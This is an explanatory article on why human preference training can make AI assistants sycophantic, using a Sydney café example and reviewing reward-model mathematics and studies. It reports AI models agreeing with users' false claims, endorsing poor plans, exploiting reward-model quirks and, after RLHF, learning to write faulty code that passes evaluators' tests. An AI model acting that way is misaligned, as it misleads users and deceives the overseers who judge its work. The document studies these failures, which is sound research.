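# Why human preference data rewards agreement on facts and support for decisions differently

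## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that first learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing and are then trained further to be useful in conversation. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two possible answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This method is useful because most people can tell which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

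People sometimes prefer an answer that takes their side. The result is usually called sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with or supports a user when it should offer a correction, qualification or objection. The user may have stated something false or announced an unwise plan. Anyone with a search engine can usually check a statement while comparing the two answers, but the merit of a plan tends to become clear only later, if ever.

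RLHF is now one of several parts of this further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF still shapes an assistant's manner more than the other parts do.

### One pair, from message to record

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is moving to Sydney to open a café, and that she expects plenty of government workers as customers because Sydney is the capital. Her message contains a false claim (the capital of Australia is Canberra) and a plan that may or may not be good. The model produces two answers. Answer A calls the move a great idea, agrees that a capital city means steady weekday trade, and adds a checklist of permits. Answer B corrects the claim about the capital, asks how much of the business depends on office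 workers, and suggests budgeting rent for a slow first year. A rater picks A.

A preference pair consists of the message, the two answers and a record of which one won. The rater may have liked the checklist, the encouragement, the agreement about Sydney or the length of answer A, but the pair doesn't include the reason. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of how Anthropic trained its assistants, discarded comparisons with the weakest expressed preference and counted all the others equally. The winning answer may also be incorrect because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the other one.

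Single choices are also noisy. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the paid raters only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training therefore depends on having many comparisons, and Bai and colleagues collected roughly 118,000 for helpfulness alone.

### From choices to scores

The developer next fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its output replaced by a single number: a message and an answer go in, a score comes out. What gives the score a meaning is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to one message, the probability that a rater chooses A is

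P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

The expression on the right is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the percentage the same. The formula can also be inverted to turn a percentage into a score difference, d, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose A 55% of the time, the odds are 0.55 to 0.45, or about 1.22 to 1, and d is about 0.2. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a difference of 2 to 88%.

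For each pair, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the scores to reduce that loss. The adjustment from a pair is proportional to one minus that probability, so choices the model already rated as very likely barely change the scores. If raters judge a hundred pairs like the café one, they pick the agreeing answer 55 times. When the two answers' scores are equal, every pair pushes on the difference between them with the same force, so the 55 choices outweigh the 45 and the difference grows in favor of the agreeing answer. Once it reaches 0.2, each of the 55 choices pushes it up with a force of 0.45, and each of the 45 pushes it down with a force of 0.55. Both sides total 24.75, so the difference stops changing.

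In practice, a reward model is typically trained on each pair once, not on a hundred ratings of the café message, so it has to generalize from one message to others that share some feature with it. A preference for agreement affects the scores only if it recurs across many unrelated conversations. The effect can be rather general, though, because the reward model scores the answer together with the message. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that the resulting bias need not favor either side of a dispute. The same reward model can reward endorsing a claim to one user and endorsing its opposite to another.

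For the reward model that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness data, the formula's predictions from the fitted scores matched raters' real choices very closely. A model that predicts raters this well also reproduces their blind spots. The same researchers trained a second reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and ran it on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was confidently wrong in a few cases, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a fluent but subtly mistaken account of how Americans elect a president far above an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's staff had written those answers by hand, so they differed from the model's training data, which may explain part of the error.

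### From scores to an assistant

Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant itself. The assistant writes an answer to a message, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times without a person reading the answers.

Pushed far enough, the process finds answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a separate reward model to each half, and training an assistant against just one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples the two sets of scores rose together. Beyond that, the reward model in use gave the assistant higher marks than the one held back, which suggests that the assistant was by then exploiting the quirks of a particular reward model. Developers guard against this with a penalty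 for drifting away from the starting model. Training seeks the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

average of s(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a message, y is an answer to it from the new model π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and is zero if they are the same. λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(s/λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

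Suppose the reward gap is 0.2, as before, and the starting model gives only the two café answers, each half the time. With λ at 1, the trained model gives the agreeing answer 55% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. With λ at 0.1 it does so 88% of the time, and with λ at 0.05, 98%. If the developer trains hard enough, by setting λ low, a slight preference among raters can become near-certain behavior in the assistant. Real training only approximates this ideal, and Shapira and colleagues prove more generally when training amplifies a preference in this way.

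A reward model can also steer answers without any change to the assistant's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model draws N answers to a message and returns the one with the highest score:

returned answer = whichever of y₁, …, y_N has the largest s(x, y)

Only the order of the scores matters here, so a margin of 0.2 has the same effect as a margin of 2. In the café example, the agreeing answer wins if it appears at least once in N draws. The probability of that is 1 − (1/2)^N, or 75% for two draws and about 94% for four. Bai and colleagues mostly drew 16 answers when they used this method to collect data.

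Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the same recorded choices between pairs of answers. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization.

### Who makes the choice

The rater of the café answers could be the woman who wrote the message, someone paid to judge a stranger's message, or a customer using a product. Each of these raters can know different things when choosing.

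Bai and colleagues had the people who wrote the messages judge the replies. These raters, hired through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from there, typically about four times. Someone who writes a message knows what she meant and knows things she left out, such as the size of her savings or that her cousin already runs a café on the same street. But she is badly placed to notice her own mistakes. If she believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, she has no reason to look it up until a reply contradicts her, and then she has to decide whether to doubt the reply or herself. The researchers told the raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The task also invited raters to discuss plans and decisions, but a rater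 who makes up a café to fill a work session knows no more about its prospects than anyone else.

Someone judging answers to another person's message starts without that person's attachment to the claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested answers to 266 common misconceptions. Five raters, none of whom was the person who supposedly held the belief, compared each pair of answers, one agreeing with the misconception and one correcting it. The researchers expected this distance to make the ratings more reliable, but it helps only up to a point because a judge may share the false belief. They also barred the raters from using the internet, to imitate oversight by people who lack the relevant expertise. With a browser, a judge could have checked the claim about Canberra in seconds, so a judge's knowledge of facts depends partly on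 what the developer allows. But the judge cannot find out about the savings or the cousin unless the message mentions them.

Practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a message should also rate the answers to it. Lambert traces the question to the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman and gives avoiding sycophancy as the reason to use a separate rater. This is difficult in conversations of several turns because the author has to be there to continue them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating, in which people judge the answers to their own messages, produces more sycophantic reward models than independent rating does, but they do not test this.

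A live user writes her own prompt and has something at stake, because she really is moving to Sydney. Products occasionally show users two answers side by side and ask which is better. More often, they put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single answer, which records approval without any comparison. According to Lambert, whether such choices are used to train later models or only to evaluate them depends on the application. A live user knows her circumstances better than any paid rater could, and she is the only one of the three who will find out how the café does. But she clicks when the answer arrives, months before she can know how the café has done.

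### Where the suspicion came from

In 2021, before most of the evidence was available, Ajeya Cotra argued that human ratings might make models sycophantic. In *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, she imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the child has no test that would expose them. Cotra took no measurements, but she reasoned that a powerful future model trained on the approval of fallible evaluators could turn out the same way. For example, a model acting as a financial adviser could steer customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

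In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions in which the user first introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for instance on politics or philosophy. The models tended to side with the user. Sharma and colleagues credit both Cotra and Perez's group with the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences drive such behavior, but the 2022 results did not fit this hypothesis well. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models agreed with the user's stated opinion before any RLHF, and RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it.

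That last paper measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training, and its results differ for two parts of the hypothesis. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger described as usually wrong. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with further training gave way more often. Preference pairs are only one part of that further training, so this doesn't establish that they are the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most often after learning to imitate example answers, and training on preferences reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so their results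 concern claims and not decisions.

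## Agreeing with a claim and supporting a decision

The plan to open a café in Sydney can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers use the word sycophancy for both agreeing with claims and supporting decisions, and results from one can mislead about the other. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a benchmark of personal advice.

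An answer shows factual agreement when it accepts a claim the user has stated or implied, whether or not the claim is true. It shows decision support when it endorses something the user has done or plans to do. The winning café answer contained both. Neither is sycophantic in itself, since people are often right and many plans are good.

### Testing agreement with a claim

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compare the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer, here called t.

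Genuine agreement: y = c and c = t

Sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ t

Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. If the model answers 5, it is agreeing sycophantically, and if it answers 6, it is correctly disagreeing. If the user instead believes the answer is 6 and the model answers 5, the model is disagreeing but wrong, so disagreement alone doesn't count as correct.

A model that is poor at arithmetic might answer 5 whatever the user believes, though. The counterfactual test checks for this by asking the same question without the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to alter a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses the model's own earlier reply as the baseline, so a model is sycophantic if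 it corrects a false claim and then accepts it after the user pushes back. Vennemeyer and colleagues use the neutral question as a filter, which makes ignorance an unlikely explanation when the model repeats a user's mistake. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the question only if at least 80% were correct and the model gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer.

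A change of answer is not enough to show sycophancy. If the correct answer is 6, a model that moves from 5 to 6 because the user says so has improved, and Ye and colleagues class such a move as non-sycophantic. Sometimes the user's statement is real evidence, for example when a nurse reports that her ward has changed its dosing rules. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Katherine Atwell's group to count as sycophancy only the part of a shift that goes beyond what an ideal reasoner would make on the same evidence, which requires someone to decide what the ideal reasoner would believe.

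A rater cannot run the counterfactual test, which is meant for the trained model, because a preference pair contains no neutral version of the message. She can only see whether an answer repeats the claim and, if she checks, whether the claim is true. In preference data, the comparison between c and t therefore matters most.

Users often leave the claim unstated. Someone who asks which Sydney suburbs house the most federal ministries assumes that Sydney is the capital, and an answer that only lists suburbs accepts that assumption. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call this premise endorsement in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. Researchers have studied it less than open agreement. Ye and colleagues counted 44 papers on models that openly give in on a checkable matter and 11 on models that leave a flawed premise unchallenged.

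### What a decision rests on

Much of the work on support for decisions comes from a group around Myra Cheng at Stanford. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures an action endorsement rate, which is the share of answers that affirm what the user did, out of those that explicitly affirm or decline to affirm it. Cheng and colleagues note that leaving out answers with no explicit position probably misses some support, because a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and receives a list of next steps may reasonably conclude that X was fine.

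This kind of rate measures how often a model endorses actions. Whether a plan deserved the endorsement depends on what it is based on, and most plans are based on a mixture of things.

| What the plan rests on | In the café plan | What a rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Sydney is the capital; the rent is what she says it is | Often a good deal, from a reference source or from the message |
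| Forecasts | Office workers will buy coffee there every weekday | Only whether the forecast is plausible; the outcome comes later |
| Values | She would rather risk her savings than keep her present job | Nothing, unless she mentions it |
| The right to choose | The savings and the career are hers | Usually clear, but it does not make the plan a good one |

A plan can also fail because it draws a bad inference from a true premise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency because it doubled in value last month, which he takes as proof of a guaranteed path to wealth. The price may well have doubled, but one good month doesn't guarantee future gains. The paper distinguishes informational sycophancy, which is agreement with claims that evidence can disprove, from cognitive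 sycophancy, which is uncritical alignment with a user's interpretations and judgments. Praise for the cryptocurrency plan fits the cognitive type.

Respecting someone's right to choose is easy to mistake for approving of the choice, so the two need separate treatment. If a user plans to spend her savings on a café, telling her "It's your decision" acknowledges that the money is hers but leaves open whether she should spend it that way. An assistant can respect her right to choose and still object to the plan.

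For most decisions nobody can write down the correct answer t, so researchers can't compare a model's response with it. They can still run the counterfactual test by keeping the facts fixed and changing which side the user is on. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In each case the forum had decided that the person who posted was not at fault. A language model retold each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models then gave a verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts. The figure was 15% for the Claude and Gemini models and 68% for the smallest Llama model. A result like this shows that a model is siding with whoever is asking, even when nobody has settled which verdict is right.

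The same idea applies to the café decision, although it has no opposing party. Two versions of the woman's message could describe identical savings, rent and experience, with one leaning towards opening the café and the other towards staying in her job. If the assistant applauds both choices, her lean has determined its response. The test doesn't show which choice was better.

### Warmth, emotional validation and face

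Warmth is a friendly or caring manner, whatever the answer says about the claim or the plan. Emotional validation means telling users that their feelings are understandable. This doesn't require endorsing their view, but the wording can end up doing so. Du and colleagues give the example of a user who is furious at a colleague and hears "You're absolutely right to be that angry". Calling the anger understandable would be a comment only on the user, whereas this reply also suggests that the colleague did something to deserve it. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI made this distinction in a passage on mental health that it added to its published rules for its models in October 2025. Under that passage, the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress.

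Li and colleagues propose three conditions for an answer to count as sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-description, and the answer must shift towards it. The shift must also damage what they call epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed caveat, leaving a premise unexamined or expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. Warmth, empathy and agreement don't meet this last condition on their own. Three annotators tried the scheme on 48 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.67 on the overall verdict but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. That level of agreement is workable, although the trial was small.

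Researchers in the field mostly share this leniency towards tone. Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21. But individual experts differed a great deal, so an average near zero doesn't mean everyone was indifferent.

Vennemeyer and colleagues could tell genuine from sycophantic agreement by checking the answer to a problem such as 18 − 12. They had no such standard for praise, because calling someone "brilliant" for solving it may be fair for a five-year-old and absurd for an adult. They therefore described the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so that no praise for solving the problem could be deserved. Judging whether support for a decision is excessive requires the same sort of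 knowledge about the person.

Face theory offers a reason to group these behaviors. In the 1950s, the sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the favorable self-image people try to maintain around others. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, divided it into two wants. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and criticism threatens it. Negative face is the wish not to be imposed on, and even good advice can threaten it because it presses the listener to act. Much of ordinary politeness serves to soften such threats.

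Cheng, Yu and colleagues build on this to define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. An assistant can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge. *ELEPHANT* covers four forms: validating the user's emotions and perspective, giving vague suggestions when the user needs clear guidance, adopting the user's framing without question, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Factual agreement is a special case under this definition, since a correction threatens the user's standing as a knowledgeable person. Preserving face could therefore be a motive for both factual agreement and decision support, though a shared motive wouldn't make them the same behavior.

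Social sycophancy is also broader than decision support, which concerns the substance of a reply rather than its wording. A vague, hedged reply to the café message may spare the woman's feelings without endorsing anything. An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), separated measures of wording, such as emotional validation and indirect language, from measures of substance, such as declaring the user to be in the right.

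The concept has some weaknesses. Brown and Levinson treat disagreement as a threat to positive face, because it implies that the listener is mistaken, whereas Cheng and colleagues classify avoiding correction under negative face. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that critics consider the theory too closely modeled on Western, individualistic manners. The concept also depends heavily on what counts as "excessive". For some datasets, they compare models' answers with people's, but they don't claim that people give the ideal amount of affirmation.

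### Hard cases

Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe a user who writes "I think I did something wrong…" and is told that they did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense. A benchmark of agreement would score this answer as independent because it contradicts the user's stated belief, but the answer still supports the user's decision by endorsing their actions. Whether it is sycophantic depends on what the user did. The reassurance is probably accurate if the user forgot to return a phone call. But if they secretly read a partner's messages, they were right to think they had done something wrong, and the assistant withheld an objection.

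A man might tell an assistant that he plans to quit his job because his online shop sold $9,000 of goods last month, when the order list he pasted into the message adds up to $900. If the assistant replies "with sales like that, hand in your notice", it both agrees with a false claim and supports a decision. It could instead correct the figure and still support quitting, because he has two years of savings and the job is making him ill, or accept the $9,000 and advise him to wait. To find out which behavior raters reward, researchers have to label each answer twice, once for whether it agrees with the claim and once for whether it supports the plan.

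Sometimes an answer supports a decision without making a false claim. Suppose a woman wants to let an AI system pay her bills and invest what is left, and she correctly states her balances, the fee and the system's permissions. If an answer calls the arrangement excellent but doesn't mention what happens after a bad trade or whether she can reverse a payment, a fact-checker will find nothing to correct. Li and colleagues would still count the answer as a failure if the omissions are material, since their third condition covers missing caveats and alternatives. Du and colleagues make a similar point about flattery between people, which can be factually accurate but biased in its evaluation. But no answer can list every risk, and a rater who knows little about such systems won't notice which ones are missing. Support might even be the right response if she would gladly accept lower returns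 so that she never has to think about money again.

Other plans deserve support. Suppose a nurse has a signed contract for a better-paid job, a place to live near it and no ties to the town she would leave, and she asks whether to go. Answering "yes" supports her decision and is also good advice, like agreeing with a claim that is true. An assistant that invented objections to look independent would serve her worse. For the same reason, a dataset in which supportive answers usually win is weak evidence of sycophancy until someone shows that they also win when the plan is bad.

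A reply can be warm and still oppose a decision. "I can see how much you want to leave that office, and you've clearly put your heart into this. I wouldn't sign the lease yet" does this for the café plan, while "The plan is adequate. Sign the lease" supports the plan coldly. When a rater prefers a warm endorsement to a curt objection, she may be responding to the warmth, the endorsement or both. To separate them, researchers need pairs of replies with the same tone and different verdicts. An example from Li and colleagues comes close. A user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is ready for a top conference. One reply praises the introduction's strengths and suggests checking a few things before deciding. The other says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that the introduction sounds ready. Both are friendly, but only the second removes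 the doubt without giving a reason.

### Is "this plan is good" just another claim?

One could object that this distinction exaggerates a grammatical difference. "Opening the café is a good idea" is itself a claim. If the user asserts it and the model repeats it, then y = c, and supporting the decision is factual agreement on an unusual subject. Some of the literature leans toward this view. Ye and colleagues group checkable claims and subjective opinions together as the user's position, and the experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Li and colleagues apply the same three conditions to both.

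The objection is correct about the grammar and may be correct about truth. Perhaps there is a fact about whether the café was a good idea, and we could know it in ten years. But the two cases differ in what a rater can check when she chooses between replies. She can look up Australia's capital but not the café's takings for next year. *ELEPHANT*, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, draws much the same contrast. It says that people can verify a factual answer against outside sources, but that a single reply to a personal question gives them little basis for judging whether it is too affirming.

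A developer who worries that preference data rewards agreement with false claims can catch many of the errors by giving raters a browser or paying someone to recheck a sample of pairs. No comparable check exists for a forecast about a café. If the reply to the objection is right, giving raters a browser should noticeably weaken their preference for answers that repeat a falsehood, but have much less effect on their preference for answers that endorse a plan.

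The weak point in this explanation is that claims aren't always easier to check than plans. Sharma and colleagues kept their raters off the internet, which could make a common misconception as hard to assess as a business plan. Even with internet access, a careful rater may be unable to settle a claim about the causes of a war or the side effects of a new drug. Some plans, however, are obviously bad when they are proposed. Most people can see the danger of moving a whole pension into one cryptocurrency, and anyone who adds up the order list can see that the online shop won't replace a salary. A financial planner could also find faults in the café budget that an ordinary rater would miss. The difference between claims and plans is therefore one of degree. It should hold for typical raters and messages, but better tools for raters could narrow it.

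A firmer distinction is that good advice about a plan depends on what the person wants, though a plan rests on more than that. Australia has the same capital for everyone, so if two users with different wishes get different answers about it, at least one answer is wrong. But two people with the same savings and prospects can rightly get different advice about the same café if one dreads losing money and the other dreads another ten years in an office. People tend to express what they want and what they hope to hear in the same words. "I really want to do this" is relevant information about what would make the woman happy, but it also shows which answer would please her. A rater comparing two replies often can't tell which of these the supportive one was responding to.

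## Why raters choose answers that match a stated view

A rater who picks the answer calling Sydney the capital of Australia has usually just read a correction in the other answer. She might still choose the wrong answer for any of three reasons. She may, like the user, believe that Sydney is the capital and prefer the answer that agrees with her, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. She may be unsure and choose whichever answer makes the better case, which is persuasion. Or she may know that the capital is Canberra but think it unkind to contradict a user who is excited about her café, which is courtesy.

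The remedy depends on the reason. Better information would help a rater who is mistaken or unsure, whereas a courteous rater already has it.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | If the question gets harder | If the rater is an expert | If the rater did not write the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | More agreement, if "harder" means that more people hold the mistaken belief | Less agreement | Less agreement, depending on how common the belief is among raters |
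| Persuasion | More agreement, if the false answer is well argued | Less agreement, unless the argument is beyond the expert too | Little change |
| Courtesy | Less agreement, because fewer raters know that the claim is wrong | No less agreement, and perhaps more | Unclear: a stranger isn't the one being corrected, but may feel for the user |

A question can be hard because a mistake is popular or because the subject is obscure. Many people wrongly believe that humans use only ten percent of their brains, so raters should often favor answers that match their own belief about it. Few people have a view on whether a probability density can exceed one (it can), so most raters have no belief to match and depend on the arguments in the answers.

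Courtesy is an unusual reason to choose a matching answer because a rater must know the truth to put the user's feelings ahead of it. It should therefore be easiest to see on easy questions and among experts. When the rater wrote the message herself, the feelings at stake are her own. A correction may convince her but still hurt, and she may rate the answer lower for that reason.

### Misconceptions judged by strangers

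Discussions of this question usually start with an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions. They took about 75 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches. To rank the misconceptions by difficulty, the researchers asked Claude 2 whether each one was true and sorted them into eight levels by the probability it gave to "true". "Vaccines are dangerous" was in the easiest level and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was in the hardest.

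The answers were of three kinds. A bare correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right." An explained correction was a paragraph refuting the claim. A sycophantic answer was a paragraph defending the claim, written by a model told to deceive people subtly. The researchers sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so raters saw a falsehood about as persuasive as the writing model could produce.

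The human raters compared only the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons, and were told little more than to choose the better answer. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers also scored all three kinds of answer with the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher about 45% of the time.

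A bare correction is blunt, and it is also unhelpful because it gives the user no reason to change her mind. A reward model could therefore score it low without favoring agreement. Adding an explanation reversed the result for most misconceptions, which suggests that much of the 95% figure is due to the missing explanation.

Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment as a measure of whether independent workers can tell convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods. It is therefore mainly a test of persuasion. None of the human raters was defending a view they had just typed, so the experiment could reveal little about loyalty to one's own stated view.

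Self-agreement could still have played some part, because some raters presumably believed some of these common misconceptions, and the researchers did not ask them what they believed. The difficulty scale can't separate self-agreement from persuasion either. The researchers offer Claude 2's probability as an imperfect proxy for how likely a person is to believe the claim, so both causes predict more sycophantic choices at the harder levels. Courtesy predicts fewer, so it doesn't explain the trend, though it may explain some of the sycophantic choices on easy items.

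The scale is also rough. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the eight levels differ by less than a percentage point. The harder misconceptions may also be less wrong. The researchers concede that some of their statements may be true, and the hardest level includes the claims that there is an epidemic of sleep loss and that junk food has made human diets worse. A rater who agrees with the user on those claims isn't clearly mistaken.

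### Measuring belief and persuasion separately

A later experiment did record what people believed before they read any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. A judge read a factual claim about the disease and called it true or false. An AI advisor then argued for one side over three rounds, with a 50% chance of being on the right side, and the judge answered again.

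| Judge's first answer | Side the advisor argued for | Sessions that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 10.4% of 135 |
| Right | False | 50.7% of 140 |
| Wrong | True | 25.3% of 83 |
| Wrong | False | 81.1% of 90 |

Judges who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the advisor argued against it. When the advisor argued for the falsehood, judges who started out wrong ended up wrong 30 percentage points more often than judges who started out right. When the advisor argued for the truth, the difference was 15 points. The advisor's side mattered more than the judge's initial belief. Switching it changed how often judges ended up wrong by 40 points for those who started out right and 56 points for those who started out wrong.

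Both causes are therefore real, and persuasion looks like the stronger one. If anything, the comparison probably overstates the effect of belief, because people tend to start out wrong on the harder claims. But sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which gave an advisor more opportunity to persuade than a single paragraph would. The judges were also trying to establish the truth and had no user whose feelings they might spare, so courtesy didn't affect their judgments.

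Holding the mainstream view did little to protect judges from being misled. When the advisor argued for a falsehood, mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for the skeptics.

Persuasion also works on people who have tools and are paid to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten engineering and computer science students to decide whether programs written by a model were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict. They accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after the model had gone through RLHF. They typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and the trained model had learned to write faulty programs that passed them. Another group had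 three minutes to check answers about a long passage, and accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0%. These results aren't sycophancy, because nobody had stated a view for the model to match. But a model that has become better at defending wrong answers can presumably also defend a user's mistake.

Raters say they value accuracy. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed the choices of 1,396 people from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), who first rated how much they valued various qualities in an answer and then scored answers to messages they had written. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. But people who gave a quality high priority favored answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, not answers that scored higher on a text measure of that quality. A rater who values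 accuracy may therefore reward an answer that looks accurate to her. Chen and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

### When a correction feels rude

There is less evidence for courtesy as a reason, and most of it concerns matters of opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss contested questions with a chatbot, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each participant got one of four versions of the same model: a baseline with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The accuracy-first version was also supposed to stay respectful, but participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the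 baseline. It was nonetheless the most reliable of the four, with 81.9% accuracy in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

These participants had stated their own opinions, so the ratings include answers that contradicted the rater. But the question about the working week has no correct answer. Someone who found the chatbot disrespectful may also have thought it was wrong, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people marked an answer down because it hurt their feelings or because they favor answers that match their own opinion.

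Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the baseline chatbot and the two sycophantic versions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants could ask for the same chatbot or a different one next time, without knowing which version they had used. They showed no demand for more sycophancy than the ordinary model supplied. This may be because ordinary models are already agreeable enough. Naveed and Fain's baseline sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

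Real preference data gives a hint that courtesy plays a part. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer in several datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a message and vote between two models' answers, the more agreeable answer tended to win on contested claims. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18.8 percentage points when the user seemed hostile to disagreement, but by only 6.0 points when the user seemed ambivalent. The courtesy explanation predicts this difference, but the voters had written the messages themselves, and those who seemed hostile to disagreement may just have been surer that they were right. The pattern was also reversed in another of the datasets, Community Alignment.

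None of these studies used the more precise test of asking raters the factual question first, then checking whether those who got it right still chose the answer that repeated the user's mistake.

### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues turn self-agreement into a prediction about data collection. For a message x with a false claim in it, they consider every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, the raters' bias is

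B(x) = average over those pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)).

When B is positive, raters lean towards agreement, and under the paper's idealized assumptions the reward model will too. Self-agreement raises B whenever raters share the user's mistake. Raters who sincerely wrote the message themselves always share the mistake, at least until they read the answers, while other raters share it only sometimes. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect author-coupled rating, in which people rate answers to their own messages, to produce more sycophantic reward models than rating by strangers.

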